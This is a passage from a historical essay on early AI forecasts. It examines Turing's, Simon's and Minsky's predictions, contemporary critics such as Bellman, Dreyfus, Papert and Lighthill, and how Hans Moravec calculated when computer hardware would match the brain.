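The 1962 win cannot explain the forecasts Simon and Minsky had made by 1961. It may have encouraged later ones, since many people came to believe that computers had solved checkers. But by 1967, when Minsky wrote that AI would be substantially solved within a generation, anyone who followed the game closely could have known about the eight losses.

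### Turing's child machine

Turing made his forecast before any of these programs existed. He thought that engineers would be able to build a large enough memory and that existing machines were probably fast enough already, so the remaining problem was writing the program. In his 1950 paper he estimated that he could produce about a thousand binary digits of program a day, and that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working every day, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits, roughly the billion digits of memory he thought the machine would need. The estimate also depends on their making no mistakes and knowing what to write.

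Turing wanted a faster method and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind, then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The programmers would only have to write the mechanism, and he guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. If one child machine learned badly, the experimenter could change it and try again. This would resemble evolution, except that the experimenter could work out the cause of a weakness and choose a change likely to fix it.

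Turing saw that rewards and punishments would teach slowly, because each one conveys very little information, so he also wanted to give the machine orders in a symbolic language. He had already taught one simple child machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing's plan depended on the child's brain containing little mechanism, which he presented only as a hope. If evolution has built a lot into a newborn's brain, such as ways of seeing, moving and picking up language, the programmers would have to supply much of that or find a way for the machine to learn it. He admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments for his forecast. He also left open whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, and recommended trying both.

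### Why small successes did not carry over

The combinatorial explosion was the clearest obstacle. With b possible moves at each turn, looking d half-moves ahead (a half-move is one side's move) produces b^d lines of play. In chess, assuming 30 possible moves at each turn, four half-moves give 810,000 lines and eight give about 656 billion. Dr. Dobb's gives Shannon's estimate for complete games as 10^120, more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

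Heuristics help enormously, which is partly why they were misleading. Suppose that a rule of thumb lets the program consider only the five best moves out of 30:

| Half-moves ahead | All 30 moves | Best 5 moves only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 25 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 625 |
| 8 | about 656 billion | 390,625 |
| 16 | about 4 × 10^23 | about 153 billion |

At eight half-moves, the rule cuts the work by a factor of about 1.7 million, so a researcher who tested this program at that depth might well think it had overcome the combinatorial explosion. But the number of lines still multiplies by five with every half-move. At sixteen half-moves, the selective program must search 153 billion lines, which is nearly as bad as exhaustive search at eight. Moravec later blamed the slow progress on a shortage of fast computers, but extra speed helps this kind of search less than one might expect. If a program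 considers all 30 moves, a machine a thousand times faster can search only about two half-moves deeper.

The Logic Theorist's own results showed signs of this. Newell, Shaw and Simon noticed that the time for a proof rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step. With all the earlier theorems available, the program proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. With only the axioms and one earlier theorem, it needed three steps and fifteen minutes, 90 times as long. If every further step also multiplied the time by about 9.5, a ten-step proof would take nearly 200 years. Two timings of one theorem are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show why success with short proofs was weak evidence of success with long ones.

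The test problems also required almost no common-sense knowledge. The Logic Theorist needed only a short list of axioms and theorems. But someone drafting a sick-leave policy has to know that illnesses spread, that some employees will pretend to be ill, and that a parent may need to stay home with a sick child. Nobody had written such facts down for a computer, and there was no obvious limit to how many it would need.

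Adding facts could also make the search harder. The Logic Theorist took about 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems in memory, because so many of the steps they suggested led nowhere. With only the axioms and one well-chosen theorem, it took 15 minutes. A person who knows more usually solves problems faster, so people must have some way of finding the relevant facts without searching through all the others. The program's test for similar shapes did this fairly well for formulas, but it is hard to see an equivalent for facts about parents and illness.

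Perception and movement were missing too. Newell and his colleagues acknowledged that their theory avoided most questions about the senses and physical action. That was a sensible limit for a theory of problem solving, but a forecast about "any work that a man can do" had to include them. In the checkers rematch, Nealey, who was nearly blind, identified the pieces largely by touch and mailed his moves to IBM on postcards. The computer received the moves as symbols, so it never had to find a piece on a board or pick one up. The main example of machine vision in Simon's 1957 speech was the program that told an O from an A.

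### Did they have other motives?

Researchers who need money have a reason to promise quick results, and companies gain from impressive demonstrations. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, predicted that demonstrating Samuel's program to shareholders would raise the company's share price by fifteen points. According to the University of Alberta page, the price did rise by that much after the demonstration, but this is weak evidence that the program caused the rise, and it doesn't show why researchers made their forecasts.

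The evidence that competition for funding produced the early dates is mostly circumstantial, and some facts count against it. The Dartmouth proposal was a request for money, but it gave no date for a human-level machine. Simon announced his predictions at a dinner for operations researchers, who were not an obvious source of grants. Turing and Good made forecasts though neither had an AI laboratory to fund. Funding may have mattered more at Stanford in 1963, when McCarthy was starting a new project, but the only evidence for his ten-year goal is Moravec's later account.

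Pamela McCorduck, who became a friend of Simon's in the 1970s, asks in the *Herbert Simon* chapter of *This Could Be Important* what drove him to such far-fetched predictions. She describes him as "sharply competitive" and drawn to winning from behind, and says that his own explanation of the 1957 predictions did not entirely convince her. She knew him well, but she met him long after he had made them, and she is guessing that his competitiveness played a part. It could explain why he announced his views so boldly, but not why Newell, who shared responsibility for the speech, agreed with them.

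The lack of a track record is a better explanation. In 1957 nobody had tried to build a thinking machine for long enough to know how such projects usually go. The Logic Theorist had taken less than two years from the first plans to a working program, and Simon had no earlier AI forecasts to compare with his own. He certainly lacked this experience, but we can only infer that this affected his dates. Later forecasts give the inference some support. By 1970 Good had moved his date later, and in 1977, after two decades of research, McCarthy gave only his range of five to 500 years.

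## Who doubted them at the time, and on what grounds?

Simon and Newell's speech appeared in print early in 1958, and by March 20 the journal had received a letter attacking it. Over the next fifteen years, other critics questioned the pioneers' predicted dates, their methods and sometimes the idea of a thinking machine. Some critics turned out to be right, though not always for good reasons, and the best of them also made a large mistake.

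### Bellman's letter

Richard Bellman, a RAND mathematician known for dynamic programming, a way of solving a large problem by breaking it into smaller ones, wrote the letter *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*. In it he jokingly recommended a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted honor as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* reprints part of the letter. A single machine can disprove a prediction that machines will never do something, while someone who predicts that they will can usually ask for more time. But Simon and Newell had given themselves ten years for their four dated predictions, so the joke fits their undated claim about "a visible future" better.

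According to Simon and Newell's *Reply*, Bellman charged that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. The charge of irresponsibility was partly about language. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote Bellman's complaint that the speech credited machines with thinking, learning and creating without carefully stating what the words meant. Simon and Newell answered that they had used the words in exactly the sense that applies to human behavior.

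That was clear, but it made their claim harder to defend. The program in the speech that told an O from an A had learned in an ordinary sense, but a child can learn much more than that. Bellman was right to ask how much of human thinking and learning their claim covered.

He was also right that the predictions were wrong, at least about the timing. Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match when it defeated Garry Kasparov on May 11, 1997, according to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine*, more than 29 years after the deadline. The charge of sensationalism is less convincing, because a forecaster who names an outcome and a date invites people to check. Simon never accepted any of the criticism. In a 1998 email, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

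### Pierce and Shannon in 1961

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, lectured at MIT in 1961 on what computers should be doing. He admitted at the start that he was no expert on them. In the discussion that followed, much of which Muehlhauser reprints, McCarthy told Pierce that he was right about current uses of computers but that his general picture was "almost completely false", because it assumed that computers would stay as they were. Pierce said that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy's points one by one.

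Minsky then bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. "These are nice bets," Pierce replied, "but how long do we have to wait?" He asked whether he would live that long. He added that people enjoy talking about the future because nobody can prove that something will not happen. Pierce had no theory of why machines might fail, but he did not need one, because Minsky's bet had no date and so could never be lost.

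Shannon, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, called Pierce's position very sound and gave technical reasons for caution. He accepted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. But the imitation might be extremely slow, and the programmers would need a complete description of the brain, which nobody had. He also thought brains and computers worked very differently. A computer did one small operation at a time and usually malfunctioned if a single connection was wrong, while a brain had a large share of its nerve cells active at once and kept working with many faulty parts.

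Shannon suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer, in which no component had a simple, easily described function. An ordinary program might identify a capital A by looking for two sloping lines and a crossbar. A programmer could point to the instruction that finds the crossbar and predict what would happen without it. In the machine Shannon imagined, a large group of components would recognize the letter together, and nobody could say what any one of them was for. He knew of very few devices like this and warned that such a computer might be very hard to invent.

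This is a good description of how today's neural networks store what they have learned, but Shannon did not expect such networks soon. In 1963 he predicted remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, and nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells in that time without a breakthrough in brain science. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

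### Taube and Gödel's theorem

The librarian Mortimer Taube made a much more sweeping objection in a 1961 book. He argued that a theorem proved by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931 rules out machine intelligence. Gödel showed that if a formal system, which derives theorems from axioms by fixed rules, is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that it cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known version of the argument, also in 1961. He argued that because a computer follows fixed rules, there must be some truth that it cannot prove. A person can see that this statement is true, so Lucas concluded that the person must be more than a computer.

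Human brains are intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, so a machine could be too. Muehlhauser could not find Taube addressing this obvious answer. It is also doubtful that a person can see the truth that the system cannot prove. That statement is only guaranteed to be true if the system is consistent, and nobody could easily check that for a program as complicated as a human mind. People also contradict themselves, and the theorem does not limit inconsistent reasoners in this way. Turing had already replied in 1950 that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits.

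Taube also argued that translation needs intuition, because the words of two languages do not match one to one. He was right about the mismatch, which caused serious trouble for translation programs. But apart from citing Gödel's theorem again, he gave little reason to think computers could not have something like intuition.

### What Dreyfus thought the programs lacked

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, made the most substantial case against the early optimism. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI program. The report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), describes impressive early results followed by unexpected difficulties in each of game playing, problem solving and translation. Pattern recognition had no easy early successes and, in his view, had soon stalled too.

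Dreyfus's clearest example of early success followed by disappointment was translation. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years, but programs still could not reliably use context to choose the right meaning of a word. Dreyfus also pointed out that Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the 52 theorems they had chosen, while a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics, or rules of thumb. Wang's result made the Logic Theorist's success weaker evidence that heuristics were the key to intelligence.

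Dreyfus thought that people avoid the programs' difficulties by using three abilities that the programs lacked.

Dreyfus used the term "fringe consciousness" for awareness of things outside the center of attention, such as a ticking clock that a person notices only when it stops. He found something similar in a chess player's spoken report, which Simon had quoted as evidence of heuristic search. The player begins, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended," and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and argued that programs could only count out. Simon thought the player had searched unconsciously before noticing the piece. Dreyfus asked why the player would switch to a slow, conscious search if the unconscious one was fast and accurate, and what the player would gain by consciously doing more of the same if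 it was inaccurate.

Dreyfus showed that chess players do something besides explicit search, but he did not show that a computer couldn't do it too. A computer could use a quick, rough process to pick out a few moves worth checking, then a slower one to check them.

The second ability was telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Dreyfus's evidence came from the General Problem Solver, which could plan a proof by ignoring minor details and filling them in later. For this, Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted the twelve operations of their logic into eight essential and four inessential ones. In his view, they had done the part that required insight themselves, before the programming began.

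Dreyfus called the third "ambiguity tolerance", the ability to make a meaning as precise as the situation requires and no more. "Stand near me", for example, means a different distance to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at a bomb test. His main example, "The box was in the pen", came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a translation researcher who had lost faith in fully automatic translation. When the sentence describes where a boy found his toy box, a reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a computer all the facts it would need for such cases. Dreyfus added that even if someone could store them all, no machine could search so long a list for every ambiguous word.

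### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an influential collection of AI papers in 1963, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon, because he was getting closer to it, even though climbing trees would never get him there.

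The same could be true of AI if different intelligent activities need different methods. Dreyfus divided them into four areas:

| Area | Examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Everyday activity without exact rules | Riddles, ordinary language, recognizing varied or distorted patterns | Failure |
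| Simple formal problems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, some kinds of logic | Success |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Limited success |

Hubert Dreyfus thought that researchers had succeeded with simple association and simple formal problems, then wrongly expected the same methods to work on other kinds of problems. He compared them to alchemists, who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Their success with mercury gave them no evidence about whether chemical methods could transmute metals.

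This is the best argument in the report, and it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. It leaves open whether AI was like the tree, but it shows that a series of successes cannot settle the question by itself. Researchers also needed a reason to believe the same method would work for harder problems.

### Where Dreyfus claimed too much

Dreyfus conceded that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a digital computer with enough time and memory could in principle simulate it by solving the equations that describe it. He considered this useless in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He also admitted that he could not set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human results.

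Elsewhere he wrote as if he had found such a limit. In his summary, he wrote that significant progress in two of the four areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort". He also claimed that a digital computer lacks ambiguity tolerance "by definition". But his examples showed only that programs with explicit rules lacked it. A computer has to store each number exactly, but the numbers can represent something vague, such as a 60 per cent chance that "pen" means a playpen.

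Muehlhauser attributes this to sloppy wording and thinks Dreyfus really meant computers running symbolic programs. That reading is probably too generous to Dreyfus, who said outright in a 1967 article that a digital computer could not exhibit intelligent behavior, and that digital computers were the only suitable kind of machine anyone knew how to design or even conceive.

### Papert's reply and a game of chess

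Newell and Simon criticized the report vigorously, according to Brey. The longest reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is often abusive, but several of its arguments are strong.

Dreyfus had argued that computers could not interpret language because the meaning of each word depends on the others, so a computer would have to know every meaning before it could work out any of them. Papert compared this to solving the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but a schoolchild can find that x is 100 and y is 1. Papert accused Dreyfus of repeatedly assuming that no method existed because he could not think of one.

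Papert also caught Dreyfus in a mistake about checkers. Dreyfus had explained the success of checkers programs by saying that they could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. Even with only five choices at each turn, that is about 95 trillion lines of play, which would take three years to explore at a million a second. The programs were searching selectively or not very far. Dreyfus's mistake undermined the sharp line he had drawn between checkers, which he thought computers could master, and chess, which he thought they could not.

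Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. He argued that even if the early programs had reached the limits of their machines, a machine with a million times the capacity might do better. Papert expected intelligence to require a great deal of knowledge and therefore a very large program, so he saw no reason to draw general conclusions from small experiments. If he was right, those experiments also could not show that AI would soon succeed, as the pioneers had forecast.

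Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" and reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves with his sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

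Dreyfus was right about the grammar, but he had used the poor play of those programs as evidence that "the boundary is near", and a much better program appeared within two years. Papert argued that if Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of finding the boundary had misled him. If it was not a significant advance because it had not won the world championship, Papert argued, then Dreyfus was only denying that computers would reach the level of the very best people, which was no objection to the ordinary goals of AI. The game did not refute what Dreyfus had said about language, since a program can play good chess without understanding a sentence.

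Later readers have judged Dreyfus more favorably than Papert did. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh analyze his criticism as one of five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), and Muehlhauser counts them among those who think Dreyfus was right on many points. Muehlhauser agrees, and finds that AI researchers often misrepresented Dreyfus's report when they answered it at all.

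### Lighthill's report

By the early 1970s, the people who funded the research had doubts too. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to review the field. His 1973 report divided it into three parts: practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and robot building, which was supposed to connect the other two. He saw value in the first two but thought the work on general-purpose robots had largely failed.

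Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. He was concerned that the facts stored in a program, like the moves in a game, can combine in too many ways. Ten facts form 120 different groups of three, while a thousand facts form about 166 million. A program that has to work out which facts are relevant together may therefore do well in a toy world of a few blocks but be too slow to be useful in an ordinary kitchen. Lighthill thought that the successful programs had avoided this problem because their designers had built in human knowledge of one narrow subject, which would not help with other subjects.

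McCarthy answered in a published review that Lighthill's three categories left out the main work of AI. In his view, researchers were studying how to represent information and solve problems in general, whether or not the results had an application or resembled the brain. Donald Michie, who led the robotics work at Edinburgh, defended that work in a televised debate with Lighthill in 1973. He could cite Freddy, a robot that used a camera and a mechanical hand to pick parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car.

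McCarthy's point about Lighthill's categories was fair, but it did not show how a general program would cope with a large body of knowledge. The robot Freddy did not show this either. It was impressive for its time, but it handled a few parts that its programmers had chosen. AI researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion and had hoped that heuristics would control it, but by 1973 they had not shown that this worked outside small problems. Lighthill's report contributed to a sharp cut in British support for the field.

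### The objections after neural networks

Bellman and Pierce objected to the pioneers' confidence and timing, so AI's later success does not count against them. Dreyfus's examples and Lighthill's argument about search were objections to symbolic AI, regardless of what the two men concluded from them. Taube's use of Gödel's theorem and Dreyfus's broader statements about digital computers were objections to any computer of the kind people then knew how to build.

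Neural networks, the rival to symbolic AI, already existed in a primitive form. A neural network is a large set of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the desired one and changes each strength slightly to reduce the error, so nobody writes rules for the task. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote in 1988 that symbolic AI relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while network research relied on statistics and took learning as its model.

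Large networks now do much of what Dreyfus thought symbolic programs could not do, and the way they do it shows that he was largely right about what those programs lacked. Given the sentence about the toy box, a modern language model represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts every list in light of the others. The word "box" helps to settle the meaning of "pen" and vice versa, and neither meaning has to be fixed beforehand. Training has already built much of the knowledge about the sizes of pens into the strengths of the model's connections, so the model doesn't search a list of facts for it.

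But these networks run on digital computers, not the different kind of machine that Dreyfus said AI would have to wait for, and they do not solve the equations of a human brain. His claim about all digital computers was wrong. Shannon's suggestion has lasted better, although in today's systems mainly the learned program, rather than the computer's circuits, spreads each function over many parts.

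In 1969 Papert and Minsky published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Some historians say that funding for network research then almost disappeared. The proofs were correct, but they did not apply to the larger, many-layered networks that later succeeded. Papert was right that size would matter, but he did not expect it to help in this way.

The combinatorial explosion behind Lighthill's argument remains, but learning has given programs a better way of deciding what to examine. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game with far more possible moves than chess. One network picked out promising moves, another judged positions, and a search then explored what might follow. This is close to the zeroing in and counting out that Dreyfus had described in human chess players, but a digital computer did both.

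## How did Hans Moravec calculate when computers would match the brain?

Moravec calculated his date, whereas most of the pioneers guessed theirs. He estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then used the rate at which computers were getting cheaper to project when somebody could afford such a machine. This method predicts when the hardware will be available, but a human-level machine would also need the right program by then. John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's doctorate at Stanford, thought the program was the real problem.

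### Moravec and McCarthy

Moravec found his computer too slow when he was programming his camera-guided cart to steer around obstacles. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) wrote that his program took several minutes to process each picture, so he often needed hours to find out whether a change had helped. He could not reasonably try some promising ideas because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100.

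Moravec blamed a lack of computing power. In a May 1976 essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he estimated that computers were about a million times too weak and compared AI with early aviation. A weak engine can lift only a nearly perfect aircraft, but a strong one can lift a crude aircraft, which the designer can then improve by experiment.

McCarthy replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), he wrote that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec wanted.

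McCarthy held this view for decades. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) said the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". These were roughly the machines Moravec had complained about. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded that this could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because the eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

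### The estimate of 1976

Moravec compared the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which cost about half a million dollars when new and executed about a million instructions a second. He started with vision:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated each image from the eye as a picture of a million dots, or pixels.
2. The part of the brain that processes vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation. He assumed that it performs a thousand such operations on each picture.
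3. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second.
4. One simple operation is to subtract from each pixel the average brightness around it, which makes edges stand out. A PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to do this to a picture 256 pixels square. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times as large and would take 160 seconds.
5. In those 160 seconds the visual system performs 1.6 million operations, so the computer was 1.6 million times too slow.

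He then reduced the gap to about 100,000, because a program does not have to apply every operation to every part of the picture. He based this reduction on judgment rather than measurement, and McCarthy thought it should have been larger.

For the whole brain, Moravec assumed 40 billion nerve cells that could each switch on or off a thousand times a second. By a measure he took from information theory, this made the brain about a million times as powerful as a PDP-10. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), he pointed out that this agreed with his figure of 100,000 PDP-10s for vision, since the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain. The agreement is rather loose, because he had chosen the reduction for vision himself and his figures for the whole brain give a ratio closer to four million. A million PDP-10s would execute a trillion (10^12) instructions a second,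 which became his first estimate.

McCarthy used Moravec's own numbers to argue against him. If the brain performs a thousand operations on each picture, and each operation takes a PDP-10 160 seconds, the machine could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The laboratory's newer machine would take about nine hours, so McCarthy thought a brute-force solution to vision "should be demonstrable". Researchers did not know which thousand operations to perform, so nobody demonstrated one.

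This is a strong objection to the idea that speed was the only obstacle. But researchers find the right operations by trying many wrong ones, and few would make much progress if each trial took 44 hours. Moravec had argued that faster machines would let people compare methods by experiment. On that view, a slow computer can hinder the discovery of a program even if it could eventually run the finished one.

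### From a trillion operations to a date

In 1976 a small computer called the LSI-11, with some extra memory, cost about $1,000 in bulk. Moravec considered it somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 and estimated that a million of them, for $1 billion, would roughly match a brain. He expected the price of computing to fall by a factor of 100 in the next five years and by 10 in the five after that, which would reduce the total to $1 million. His chart of past prices showed them falling by a factor of ten every five years. At that rate the machine would have cost $10 million after ten years, so he was counting on an unusual boom in microprocessors.

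Moravec first estimated that human-equivalent hardware was ten years away, which meant about 1986. He kept the ten-year estimate in his 1978 revision, which moved the date to 1988. He supposed that if software kept pace, machines that could think as well as people would begin to appear at the same time.

The forecast failed badly. According to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), a typical mid-1980s workstation cost about $10,000 and executed about a million instructions a second. At that price, a million dollars bought about 100 million instructions a second, one ten-thousandth of what Moravec needed. He dated the first $1,000 computer that could execute a million instructions a second to 1990. In 1976 he had assumed that $1,000 already bought something close to that speed, so much of the error was in his starting price.

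Moravec was already giving later dates in 1978. In *The Endless Frontier*, he expected the necessary computing power to be available "at great cost in a decade" and in a $10 million computer by the end of the century. He added that people disagreed about how long the programs would take. He based his date for "truly smart machines", 2010, on an analogy with evolution. Nature had taken about 300 million years to get from the first nerve cell to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so the next step was due 30 years later. This analogy is much weaker than the calculation, because different milestones would give a different date.

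Moravec's later recollection of his 1970s forecast differs slightly from the text. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had expected to need an effort on the scale of the Apollo program and "a few billion dollars". He was describing a 1974 version, so he may have lowered the cost estimate by 1976 or misremembered it.

### Starting again from the retina

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation for *Mind Children*. This time he used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot programs did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) equates this with the power of one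 Cray 2, a leading supercomputer.

Moravec first scaled up his estimate for the retina to the whole brain by comparing their numbers of nerve cells, and arrived at 10 trillion operations a second, or ten thousand Crays. In the 1998 paper he compared volumes instead. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion operations a second. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 2008 update in Scientific American, he compared weights and got about the same answer.

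| Year | Operations a second for a brain | How he scaled up | Machine and price | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1 trillion (10^12) | Visual system and count of nerve cells | Linked processors, $1 million | About 1986 |
| 1978 | 1 trillion | Same | General-purpose computer, $10 million | By about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion (10^13) | Retina, by number of nerve cells | Supercomputer, $10 million | Before 2010 |
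| 1988 | 10 trillion | Same | Personal computer, $1,000 | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion (10^14) | Retina, by volume | Home computer, about $1,000 | Before 2030 |
| 2008 | 100 trillion | Retina, by weight | Typical personal computer | About 2028–2038 |

The basic measurement hardly changed. The PDP-10's 160 seconds works out to 160 instructions per pixel, compared with 100 in the later papers. The estimate for the whole brain rose a hundredfold because Moravec changed how he extrapolated from a small part of it.

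Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain grew tenfold between 1988 and 1998, but his date for a cheap computer with that power stayed at about 2030 because he found that prices were falling faster than before. A tenfold error is a little more than three doublings, so it moves the date by about three years if the power a dollar buys doubles every year, and by about seven if it doubles every two years. The method can therefore give a useful hardware date even from a poor estimate of the brain's computing power, provided that prices keep falling.

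In 1998 Moravec reported that the power available to AI programs was doubling every year and had reached 500 million instructions a second. At that rate it would have passed 500 billion by 2008, but home computers then ran at about 10 billion. He allowed another 20 or 30 years for computers to match the brain. His forecast dates for human-level machines varied: 2010 in the 1978 article, the 2030s in 1991, "around 2020" in a 1998 comment, and 2040 in 2008.

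### Was slow hardware holding AI back?

Moravec argued that AI had progressed slowly, even as computers improved quickly, because AI programs had not gotten the added computing power. General computing power grew about a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but individual AI programs still ran at about a million instructions a second. Research groups multiplied, budgets shrank, and laboratories used the gains to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. When programs got more power in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances and computers began to recognize ordinary speech.

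In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if computing power set the pace, most researchers should not be dismissed and the rest given supercomputers. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations have enough power in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers have it in year 14. He did not think that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Moravec still believed that computing power was the main limit under the conditions of the time.

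Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's best examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on speed. They had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which a faster computer might not provide. Moravec replied that full intelligence would need both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. This was a concession, because his calculation gives no date for acquiring the knowledge.

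### Is the retina a fair sample of the brain?

Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, noted that the retina is flat, highly optimized and made of repeating circuits, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing for its size. He also objected to scaling by volume, because the brain has perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, not 100,000 times as many. Scaling by cell count would lower Moravec's figure to between 1 and 10 trillion operations a second, although Sandberg concluded that the figure was too low.

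Moravec defended using volume as a measure by arguing that two small cells take about the same resources as one cell twice as large, and that a large cell with many connections may do the work of several small ones. He admitted that extrapolating from the retina could give an estimate that was too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, which may have led to efficiently packed circuits or may have prevented better designs.

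Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, which had beaten Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. Matching Deep Blue would therefore take about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for the estimate. This hardly tests the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

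Estimates from other methods vary widely. Sandberg counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex and estimated 10^16 operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His estimate from the brain's signaling mechanisms ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, and he thought 10^15 was more likely than not enough to match human performance. He gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because the rest of the brain may work differently, and noted that some recent neural-network models of retinal cells give higher estimates.

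Moravec's 100 trillion falls inside Carlsmith's range, but the range covers a factor of 10,000. Crossing it takes 13 doublings, or 13 to 27 years at the rates above, so the date would be uncertain by that much even with a perfect forecast of computer prices.

### The hardware forecasts in 2026

The supercomputer that *Mind Children* projected for before 2010 arrived early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million, and the cluster performed more than 10 trillion operations a second, but nobody had a program that could make it think. The book's 2010 date was for the $10 million supercomputer, though critics sometimes treat it as Moravec's date for AI itself. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 attack on forecasts of this kind, an imaginary Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010.

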